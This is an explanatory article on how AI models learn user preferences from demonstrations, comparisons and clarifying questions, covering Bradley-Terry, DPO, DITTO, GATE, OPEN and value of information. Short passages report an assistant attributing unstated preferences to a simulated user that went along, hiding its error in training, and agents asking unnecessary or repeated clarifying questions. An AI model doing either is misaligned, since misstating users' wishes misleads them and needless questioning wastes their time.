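# Learning user preferences by asking, and training the asking on synthetic personas

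## What it means to learn a user's preferences

Preference learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies how a system can find out what a person wants. It is important for general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because they take requests from very different people and often have little information about any of them. An assistant can learn from examples the user supplies, the user's choices between options, or the user's answers to its questions. Since 2023, a number of researchers have tried to train models to ask better questions, mostly by having them practice on invented users played by other models.

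A vegetarian and someone who loves traditional lasagne with meat sauce might both ask an assistant, "give me a pasta recipe". They need different recipes, even though their requests are identical. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) uses a similar pair of users to explain why an assistant that answers immediately may fall back on a generic recipe. Spaghetti with tomato sauce, for example, would be acceptable to both people but would ignore nearly everything either of them cares about in a meal.

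### Hidden preferences and task ambiguity

The vegetarian's diet is a hidden preference, meaning a wish or constraint that is relevant to the request but isn't stated in it. She would readily mention her diet if asked, and may not have thought of it while typing. Other hidden preferences are harder to find out. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why people struggle to specify what they want: they don't fully know their own tastes, some tastes are hard to describe, and difficult cases come up that nobody foresaw. In the paper's example, a reader who enjoys articles about tennis might follow the professional circuit or want a better serve, and a few sample articles might not show whether they would also like tennis-themed satire.

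Users can also have hidden preferences about how an assistant replies. *PB-GRPO* (2026), which describes a method for training assistants to adapt to people in conversation, includes one invented user who is cautious and under social pressure and wants concrete advice. Another is distressed and wants patient listening rather than solutions. Both could open with the same sentence about a bad week at work.

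When a hidden preference changes what counts as a good answer, the request has task ambiguity. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) defines this as more than one task being consistent with the user's instructions or examples. The paper distinguishes it from ambiguity in the material itself. In "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task of working out whose phone it was is clear, but the sentence lacks the information to settle it. The pasta request is plainly worded, but it fits two different tasks, cooking for a vegetarian and cooking for a lasagne lover.

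Li and colleagues make this precise. They treat a task as a function $f$ that maps an input $x$ to an output $y$. For the pasta request, $x$ would be a recipe and $y$ how much a particular person would like it. Each user has a different $f$, so recommending articles to Pat and recommending articles to Avery count as two tasks within one domain. The assistant never sees $f$. It sees a specification $s$, meaning whatever the user has typed, labelled or answered so far, and builds from it an estimate $\hat f(s)$. A good procedure for gathering $s$ makes the following quantity small, on average over users:

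$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, A(f,\hat f(s))\big]$$

Here $C(s)$ measures the user's time and effort, which could be as simple as counting the words she typed. $A$ measures the disagreement between her real preferences and the estimate, for instance the average gap between the two scores over a set of recipes. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much effort counts relative to accuracy. Both terms are needed because without $C$ the best assistant might interview people for an hour before suggesting a recipe, and without $A$ it would never ask anything.

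The formula doesn't account for users whose wishes take shape during the conversation. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, point out that people typically arrive with goals that are incomplete, exploratory or inconsistent. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of a series of decisions by someone who cannot see the whole situation. In their version, the assistant sees only the messages. It cannot see the full specification of what the user needs, which stays fixed, or the user's current intent, which can start out vague and becomes more definite as the two sides talk. At each turn the assistant chooses what to write and whether to stop talking and begin the task. If it stops early, it has to guess what the user needs. The model assumes that a fixed specification exists, but a person wondering what to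 cook tonight may not have one.

### Three ways to find out

Suppose the vegetarian adds one of her favourite recipes, rigatoni with aubergine and ricotta, to her request and asks for something similar. The recipe is a demonstration, which is an example of the desired behaviour that a person produces for the system to copy or infer a goal from. It gives the assistant more information, but doesn't show whether she wants another dish with aubergine, another without meat or another that cooks in half an hour. Tamkin and colleagues study a simple version of this problem. If someone marks the sentence "The duck is in the canyon" with an X, the X could mean that the sentence mentions an animal or an outdoor place. A second marked sentence, about a duck in a museum, would make the animal reading more likely.

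She could also make a comparison, a judgement that one of two outputs is better. For example, the assistant drafts a mushroom penne and a meat lasagne, and she picks the penne. This takes her a second or two, and again she doesn't say why. Developers also collect comparisons in bulk from people other than the eventual user, and train a model towards what those people tend to prefer. This training may improve the model's recipes, but it includes no information about this cook's diet.

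Or the assistant can reply with a question: "Is there anything you don't eat?" The vegetarian answers that she doesn't eat meat. The other cook answers that he eats everything and loves lasagne. Finding out what a particular user wants by interacting with that user is called elicitation, and here the assistant can tell the two tasks apart after one exchange. Elicitation overlaps with comparison. An assistant that writes two recipes on the spot to learn from her choice is also eliciting, and Li and colleagues let a model show the user sample cases as well as ask yes-or-no and open-ended questions. How much the assistant learns depends heavily on what it asks. If it had asked whether she prefers long or short pasta, it would have used up some of her patience and might still have sent her the lasagne.

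### Models, rewards and judges

Training a model to ask the more useful question involves some machinery from the rest of the field. A language model is a program that predicts text. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after any run of tokens it assigns a probability to each possible next one. The product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole passage of $T$ tokens:

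$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The model writes by picking a token, appending it and predicting the next one. The same predictions can be used to calculate the probability of text that somebody else wrote, so a researcher can measure how much more probable a meatless recipe becomes once the model has read "I'm vegetarian". At least one method for training a model to ask depends on this measurement. The prompt is the input that the model responds to. In a conversation, it contains the user's request, the messages so far and any instructions that a developer has placed before them.

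Developers build these models in stages. During pre-training, they repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it learns patterns from a very large body of text. The resulting model writes fluently but is a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes asking a large pre-trained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, to continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then went on to produce text about executive orders, plant-breeding treaties and calendar trivia. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, and can turn a text predictor like this into a model that answers the question and stops.

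Fine-tuning a model by imitation requires examples of the right output, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a way to score outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines reinforcement learning as improving a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Lambert explains the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is a number that measures how good the result is, here 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. At first the thermostat switches the heater more or less at random, but over many trials it learns to heat the room when it is cold.

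For an assistant, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next message. The policy is the language model, since it gives a probability to every message it might send. The reward can come from various sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known version, it comes from a separate model that developers trained on people's comparisons. Lambert notes that this version normally treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode. A clarifying question fits poorly there because its benefit appears only a turn or two later, in a better recipe.

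Someone also has to decide which recipe is better. Because there are thousands to read, researchers often give the job to a model judge, a language model that scores outputs or picks the better of two. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes these judges as typically using criteria or a rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) was an early systematic study of them. Judges often compare pairs of answers, one from each of two models. The usual summary is a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a given model's answer, so 50% means the judge favors neither model overall.

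A model judge estimates what people would decide, and its errors need not cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out the resulting bias for answers that are either correct or incorrect, and the same arithmetic holds for wins and losses. Suppose that people would split evenly between a new model and an old one. The judge picks the new model in 90% of the cases where people favour it, but also in 30% of the cases where they favour the old one. It will then report a win rate of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ for the new model, when the true rate is 0.5.

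### Practice on invented users

Training usually replaces the human user with a simulated one. A language model is given a persona, which is a written description of a person, such as a vegetarian who cooks for two children on weeknights, and is told to play that person. A second model, the Questioner, receives only the person's request, in this case for a pasta recipe. The Questioner asks a few questions, the simulated user answers in character, and the Questioner writes a recipe. It earns a reward when the recipe suits the persona. Since it never sees the persona, its dependable way to earn more reward is to find out what the person cares about. Researchers measure how well the answer suits the persona in different ways. *PB-GRPO* uses a model judge to score how well the conversation satisfied the hidden preference. Andukuri and colleagues use a model called the Oracle, which reads the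 persona and writes the answer the Questioner should have reached, called the gold response. They score a conversation by how probable it makes the gold response.

Models both play the user and judge the answers. Researchers accept this because training takes thousands of conversations, more than they can easily get from real people. But the Questioner learns what works on simulated users, who may not behave like real ones. A real vegetarian may reply in two words, lose patience at the second question, or forget to mention that her children won't eat mushrooms. A simulated user can also be too agreeable. The one in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) went along with the assistant when it attributed preferences to the user that the user had never stated, which hid the assistant's error during training. Researchers therefore have to test whether a Questioner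 trained on simulated users does as well with real ones. The difference between results with simulated users and results with real ones is called the simulation gap.

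## Choosing between demonstrations, comparisons and questions

Developers who want an assistant to learn its users' preferences have to decide what information to collect. Questions take up users' time and may annoy them. Users could instead share something they have already written, such as their favourite recipes, or choose between two drafts without writing anything.

### Learning from demonstrations

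The simplest way to use a demonstration is to copy it. In imitation learning, developers record what a person did in each situation and train a policy to do the same. Fine-tuning a language model on someone's old emails is an example, where the situation is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function that would explain the person's actions, then trains a policy to earn that reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000.

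The difference between imitating a person and inferring a reward from what they do matters in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Suppose a cook always replaces bacon with smoked mushrooms in her recipes, and she now asks for a risotto, which usually calls for chicken stock. A system that only imitates her has little basis for choosing a different stock, but one that has inferred a reward for meatless dishes would use vegetable stock.

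Both methods need someone who can do the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's, which people would struggle to steer by hand. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant for a recipe may be asking because she can't write a good one herself. A system that only imitates also can't do much better than the person it copies, as *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) points out.

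An agent that learns from demonstrations also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues used recordings of an expert games tester playing Atari games. In Breakout, a good player tunnels through the wall of bricks and bounces the ball around behind it, but the tester never did this. When the researchers automatically marked the tester's play as better than the agent's, the agent's performance got worse. The tester was also fairly poor at the driving game Enduro, and demonstrations made the agent worse at that game too.

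Even a flawless demonstration fits many goals, as the vegetarian's rigatoni did. An extreme case in inverse reinforcement learning is a reward function that gives every outcome the same score. It makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any demonstration and predicts nothing. The method needs further assumptions to choose among the rewards that fit. More examples help only if they differ in the right ways. Ten aubergine recipes, for example, would still leave it unclear whether she eats chicken.

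### Learning from comparisons

People can judge which of two attempts looks more like a backflip even if they can't do one themselves. Christiano and colleagues used this kind of judgement to train agents in video games and robot simulators. An agent first acted more or less at random. The software cut its behaviour into trajectory segments, sequences of observations $o$ and actions $a$, and showed them to a person in pairs as clips of one to two seconds. The person chose the better clip, called them equally good or said they couldn't be compared, and the software discarded the pairs that couldn't be compared. The remaining answers trained a neural network $\hat r$ to estimate the reward at each moment, and the agent learned to maximise that estimate. The comparisons, reward learning and agent training ran at the same time, so the person kept seeing the agent's latest behaviour.

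To fit $\hat r$, the researchers had to assume something about how choices depend on reward. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ as

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

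If two clips have summed rewards of 2 and 1, the probability that she prefers the first is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) \approx 7.39/(7.39+2.72) \approx 0.73$. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 102 and 101 also give 73%, and equal sums give 50%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the choices people made more probable. In the example, the penalty is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if she chose the first clip and $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if she chose the second, so a surprising choice changes the estimate more. Since people make careless errors, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random. This assumption lowers the predicted probability of her choosing the first clip to $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.71$, and keeps a single mistake from having too much influence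 when one clip is obviously better.

The formula assumes that people add up the reward within each clip. They might instead judge how far the behaviour fell short of the best the agent could have done. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment that changed only the wording of the question people answered when comparing clips. A system learned near-optimal behaviour from their answers more often when the wording steered them towards one of these ways of judging than when it was neutral.

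The choice of pairs also matters. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the answers. They generated ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed people those on which the networks disagreed most. If one network gives the first clip a 90% chance of being preferred and another gives it 20%, the answer will correct at least one of them. If all three give it 95%, the answer will probably change them little. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks random pairs worked better. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from using ensemble disagreement and went back to choosing pairs at random.

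The results were impressive for 2017. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons came close to agents that received the true reward. The seven Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task took between half an hour and five hours of their time. In less than an hour, the researchers made 900 comparisons that taught a simulated robot to do repeated backflips, for which they had no reward function. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage, against \$25 for the computing.

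But people had to keep giving feedback during training. In Pong, an agent whose comparisons all came from the start of training sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on forever.

Developers later applied the same method to language models, asking people to compare two replies to a prompt instead of two clips. Comparisons suit language because fixed metrics are poor at evaluating it, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Lambert considers reinforcement learning from human feedback central to the shift of language models from academic experiments to a general-purpose technology.

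### How much an answer can carry

Comparisons are quick, but each one provides little information. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A choice between two recipes therefore provides at most one bit, and less if the assistant could have guessed the choice or if the cook sometimes picks the wrong one. If one answer in ten is random, one in twenty is wrong, and the maximum falls to about 0.71 bits. At three to five seconds each, a person working without a break could make 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that comparisons provide "a few hundred bits per hour" and considered that inefficient.

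A free-form answer can carry more information than a choice between two options. Suppose the assistant thinks that eight diets are equally likely. "Is there anything you don't eat?" could identify the user's diet in one reply, which would be worth $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Two-way choices would take at least three rounds, and probably more, because people also choose between dishes for reasons other than diet. The answer also applies to every recipe the user asks for later. But she has to type a reply, and the question works only if she knows the answer and can put it into words.

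A demonstration contains more text than a comparison or an answer to a question, though much of it may be irrelevant to the user's preferences. Its main advantage is that the user doesn't have to describe those preferences. Many people couldn't explain what makes an email sound like them, even though they write such emails every day.

### The best case for demonstrations

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) builds on this advantage with DITTO, a method that adapts a language model to one person using fewer than ten examples. DITTO first fine-tunes the model on those examples. The model then writes its own versions for the same prompts, and DITTO treats the person's text as preferred to all of them. Seven emails, with ten model-written versions of each, give 70 comparisons without anyone having to judge them. After each round of training,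 the model writes new versions, which DITTO ranks above the model's older versions and below the person's text.

The training itself uses direct preference optimization, or DPO, which doesn't need a separate reward network. It takes the Bradley-Terry formula and replaces the reward for a text $y$ written in response to a prompt $x$ with

$$\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

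Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives the text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed earlier version of the model, and $\alpha$ is a constant. A text has a high reward when training has made it much more probable. Fitting the comparisons makes the person's emails more probable relative to the model's own generic ones.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on writing by 20 authors, using seven texts from each for training and GPT-4 as the judge. It won 77% of its comparisons with other methods. They also ran a study with 16 people, who each supplied four example emails and later chose between new emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO's win rate was 68.8%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 46.9% for GPT-4 following instructions that the participants had written and refined themselves. Many of the participants were PhD students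 who were used to prompting, so inexperience is unlikely to explain GPT-4's low win rate.

This is good evidence that people can show more than they manage to say. But DITTO retrains the model and a prompt doesn't, so the gap between 68.8% and 46.9% reflects the training method as well as the difference between examples and instructions. A fairer test puts either the example emails or the written instructions in GPT-4's prompt, without retraining it. The emails then won 66 of 128 comparisons (51.6%), only slightly more than the 60 won by the instructions. None of the methods involved interviewing the participants, so a good set of questions might have drawn out what their instructions left out.

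One of the authors also provided four demonstrations and 500 comparisons. Training on the 500 comparisons did not work as well as using DITTO with the four demonstrations. This is one person's data, but the likely reason is that the model's drafts were all far from how the author writes, so choosing the less generic of two generic emails gave the model very little information about the author's style.

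Ibarz and colleagues had met a similar problem in Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress because they rarely did anything worth preferring. The researchers therefore had agents imitate a games tester first and then improve through comparisons. With about 1,000 comparisons, this method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. However, most of the comparisons came from a program that knew the true score, and human judgements gave clearly worse results in three of the games.

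Demonstrations and comparisons seem to complement each other. A demonstration gets the system to produce roughly the right kind of output, which makes comparisons between its attempts informative. Those comparisons can then improve the system beyond what the demonstrator could do. The vegetarian, for example, might paste in one recipe she likes and then choose between two variations on it.

### Assistance games

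A recipe she pastes in, a draft she picks and an answer she types are all things she does because of what she wants. Assistance games treat them all as evidence about a reward that only she knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, defines such a game as one in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive identical rewards. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which stands for what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. When the human takes an action $a$, the robot can update these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

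$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Suppose the assistant assigns a 20% chance that the cook is vegetarian, and that vegetarians would pick a mushroom penne over a meat lasagne 95% of the time, and other people 40% of the time. If she picks the penne, the chance rises to $0.19/(0.19+0.32) \approx 37\%$. Suppose the assistant asks instead, and she says she doesn't eat meat. If 99% of vegetarians and 1% of other people would give that answer, the chance rises to $0.198/(0.198+0.008) \approx 96\%$. The same formula applies to her aubergine rigatoni, which would be fairly weak evidence because meat eaters like aubergine too.

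Since both players receive the same reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot, which can then help her more (*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, 2017). A vegetarian who knows that the assistant is learning from her example might send a lentil lasagne instead of the rigatoni, because few meat eaters would choose the lasagne. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve these games and reports this kind of teaching in the solutions to larger ones.

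Christiano and colleagues note that their method is a special case of this framework, in which the human can act only by stating preferences. The framework also covers questions, since asking is an action the assistant can take.

The difficulty lies in $P(a \mid \theta)$, because what an action reveals depends on the human's whole strategy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else (*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, 2026). An assistant that expects careful teaching would read too much into a recipe that a tired cook pasted in because it was handy. The basic game also assumes that there is only one human and that she knows $\theta$. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different wishes, and finds that some of them may have a reason to misrepresent what they want.

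### Why preference training can discourage questions

Preference training for chat assistants probably discourages questions more than an assistance game does, because raters usually judge a single reply and never see the better recipe that a question might have led to. "Do you eat meat?" looks like a delay next to a finished recipe. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why assistants tend to guess. Their remedy is to judge a question by the answer it eventually leads to.

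The other difference is that developers pool the ratings of many people. Suppose 80 raters out of 100 prefer the meat lasagne and 20 prefer the mushroom penne. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a reward gap of $\ln(80/20) \approx 1.39$ in favour of the lasagne, and a policy that maximises this reward serves lasagne to everyone. The fitted reward would be the same if each of the 100 people chose the lasagne four times out of five, and then lasagne would be a sensible guess. But if the 20 who prefer the penne are vegetarians, the assistant should ask, and it can't tell the two situations apart from a single pooled reward.

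The best-known evidence on how preference training affects question-asking comes from Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues' *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023). They took real conversations in which one person was teaching, persuading or supporting another, and had GPT-3.5 write the teacher's, persuader's or supporter's next message at each point. In the emotional support conversations, 27.9% of the human messages contained a follow-up question, compared with 10.8% of GPT-3.5's. People asked for clarification in 3.1% of messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

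To look for a cause, they trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, in stages. Fine-tuning by imitation had no clear effect on whether the model asked follow-up questions at the same points as people. Preference training made the match steadily worse, with a correlation of −0.70 between the amount of training and the level of agreement. Andukuri and colleagues cite the paper as showing that such training reduces attempts to ask, but this correlation concerns when the model asks, not how often. The counts are less clear, since follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages to 16.0%, with overlapping margins of error, while requests for clarification rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. The preference data used for this training more directly support the idea that ratings penalise questions: 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. But the data were synthetic,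 so they can't show how human raters feel about questions.

### Whether newer models still answer first

In ordinary chat, models mostly answer ambiguous questions without asking what the user means. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models factual questions with several possible answers, such as "Who played Annie?", which depends on the film. Even the models most inclined to ask did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, although they also called many clear questions ambiguous. Su and Cardie think that training rewards direct answers, but they didn't test this, and they used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Failing to ask also matters less for trivia, because an assistant can list the actresses from all three films, whereas it can't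 suit both a vegetarian and a lasagne lover with one recipe.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a simulated user that corrected wrong guesses. Without instructions about ambiguity, the models usually tried to answer straight away. On the same kind of factual question, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.88.

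Models working as agents, which carry out longer tasks with software tools, ask more often. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23%, yet GPT-5.2 succeeded less often, in 3% of sessions compared with Claude's 11%. *LHAW* (2026) also tests agents on tasks with missing details. Among its trials that included questions, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38%, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. A single model's results can also vary with the setting. GPT-4.1 rarely asked in Su and Cardie's test, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that scores whole conversations and penalizes extra turns.

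As of 2026, language models still tend to answer first in chat, but this is no longer true of them in general. It is still uncertain whether preference training causes this tendency, because none of these newer studies compares the same model before and after that training. A model may also answer at once because its instructions or the test encourage it to.

Making a model ask more questions is easy. When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to seek clarification, its wrong assumptions on the factual questions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But the average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. The model repeated an earlier or already settled question 1.8 times per conversation and asked about things that made no difference to the user. The same instruction worked better on requests for charts, where it reduced wrong assumptions without lowering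 accuracy and made conversations only slightly longer. A model told to ask questions still needs a way to choose the ones worth the user's time.

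## Deciding which question to ask next

An assistant that can ask only a few questions needs to choose them well, and it can do this without being trained to ask. A developer can tell a language model to ask good questions, or software can track what the user might want and calculate which question would help most.

### Letting the model choose

In a method called generative active task elicitation (GATE), Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to write the question that would reveal the most about what the user wanted. One version of GATE asked open questions, such as which hobbies the user enjoys and why. Another asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user likes reading about health. A third made up specific cases for the user to judge, such as an article about yoga and mental health on an invented website.

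The researchers chose three tasks on which people differ: which online articles someone would want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. The study had 388 participants, roughly 20 to 30 for each combination of task and method. Each participant had five minutes to explain their preferences and then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read what they had said and estimated the probability that they would answer "yes" to each case. If it estimated 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

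Li and colleagues measured how much this score rose from its level before the participant had said anything. They also tracked it minute by minute, so methods that learned faster got more credit. To measure effort, they asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how mentally demanding the process had been.

For comparison, some participants spent their five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. On the article task, others labelled existing articles as interesting or not. GATE beat the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons of the final score and in 7 of 10 that took speed into account. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three tasks, although the samples were too small to confirm this for the bread task. Open questions were clearly better than labelling articles. On the email task, only the made-up cases gave a statistically significant improvement over knowing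 nothing about the user. Participants generally found GATE no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

People were also poor at writing the paragraphs. On the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with their paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. On the article task, participants initially rated how well their paragraphs covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. A question can bring up a case the user would not have thought of.

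GPT-4 wrote a question that seemed informative without calculating which question would be most informative, and nothing in the method checked whether the question it wrote was informative.

### Information and its value

To calculate how informative a question is, an assistant needs a measure of its own uncertainty. The usual one is entropy. If the user's preference could take several values with probabilities $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

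$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when the assistant is certain, and for two possibilities it reaches its maximum of one bit when they are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the amount by which the answer $y$ should reduce the entropy of the assistant's beliefs about the user's preferences $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid y, q]\big]$$

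The second term is an average over possible answers, because the assistant has to choose its question before it hears the reply. Dennis Lindley proposed this measure for scientific experiments in 1956.

Suppose an assistant is about to suggest a pasta recipe and could ask about the user's diet, her tolerance for spice or her favourite colour. It assigns a 50% chance that she is vegetarian and a 90% chance that she likes spicy food. It has narrowed her favourite colour to blue or green, which it considers equally likely. If she always answers correctly, the answers about diet and colour each provide 1 bit of information, and the answer about spice provides $-(0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 0.47$ bits. An assistant that maximised information gain would rank the questions about diet and colour equally.

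What the assistant needs to know is how much an answer would improve the recipe. This is the value of information, a theory that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* traces to Lindley and to Ronald Howard's work in 1966. Let $b$ be the assistant's current beliefs and $U(\theta, a)$ the benefit of taking action $a$ for a user with preferences $\theta$. If the assistant acts now, the best it can expect is

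$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

After an answer $y$ its beliefs change to $b_y$, and it can choose again. The value of the question is the expected improvement:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Suppose the assistant loses 10 points for a wrong guess about diet, because the vegetarian can't eat the dish. It loses 1 point for a wrong guess about spice and none for colour. Without asking, it would get her diet wrong half the time, for an expected loss of 5 points. A correct answer removes that loss, so the diet question is worth 5 points. The assistant would get spice wrong a tenth of the time, so the spice question is worth $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ points.

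| Question | Assistant's belief | Information in the answer | Cost of a wrong guess | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 50/50 | 1 bit | 10 points | 5 points |
| Spice tolerance | 90/10 | 0.47 bits | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| Favourite colour | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 points | 0 points |

The colour question is as informative as the diet question and completely useless.

Real answers are less reliable, because the user might misread the question or not know her own preference. If her answer about diet is right only 80% of the time, the assistant is still 20% likely to be wrong after hearing it. The remaining entropy is 0.72 bits, so the answer carries about 0.28 bits of information. The expected loss falls from 5 points to 2, so the question is worth 3 points. Compared with a fully reliable answer, this one provides 72% less information but is worth only 40% less.

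Unreliable answers can also make a relevant question worthless. Suppose her answer about spice is also right 80% of the time, and she says she dislikes spicy food. By Bayes' rule, the assistant's probability that she likes it should fall from 90% to $0.18/(0.18+0.08) \approx 69\%$. The assistant would suggest the spicy recipe whatever she answered, so the question is worth 0 points even though it gives about 0.1 bits of information.

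To calculate the value of information, someone has to decide how bad each mistake would be. Information gain doesn't require this, so it is easier to apply, and relying on it does little harm when every question on the list is relevant to the task.

### Calculating the best comparison

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, a system that chooses questions using Bayesian optimal experimental design. OPEN treats each question as an experiment, picks the one with the highest expected information gain, and uses a language model to put it into words.

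OPEN first has GPT-4 list ten features that might matter in a domain, such as whether a news article discusses science, and rank them by importance. It assumes that each user has a positive or negative weight for each feature, and that how much she likes an article is the sum of its features' weights. OPEN starts with a wider range of possible weights for the features that GPT-4 ranked highly. In each question, the user chooses between two options with two features each. Ten features give 45 possible options and 990 possible pairs, few enough for software to score them all.

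The chance that she picks one option over another follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the summed weights in place of the rewards. Suppose OPEN assigns equal probability to two sets of weights. She would choose the science article 90% of the time under one set and 10% under the other. Her choice would then raise the probability of one set to 90%, a gain of $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. But if she would choose the article 50% of the time under both sets, her choice would be just as hard to predict and would reveal nothing about which set is right, because she would be indifferent under either one.

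GPT-4 turns the winning pair into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option. After the user chooses, OPEN updates its estimate of the user's preferences with a particle filter, which keeps a large sample of possible sets of weights. Sets that made the user's choice more probable count for more. OPEN then draws a new sample around those sets and picks the next question.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on news recommendation, with about 40 people for each combination of questioning and prediction methods. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. They measured how much and how quickly the predictions became more accurate. OPEN did best overall. When OPEN's model made the predictions, OPEN's comparisons worked better than ones GPT-4 chose without any calculation. Results were much worse when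 participants had to interpret the lists of features without GPT-4's wording. Participants found OPEN about as demanding as the other methods.

The evidence that OPEN beats GATE's open questions is less clear, because the two systems also made their predictions differently. When GPT-4 made the predictions for both, open questions did far better than OPEN's comparisons. OPEN did better only when its own model, which can't process free-form answers, made the predictions. Its advantage therefore came from using the answers better rather than from asking better questions. Participants complained that GPT-4 repeated itself and ignored their answers when asking open questions.

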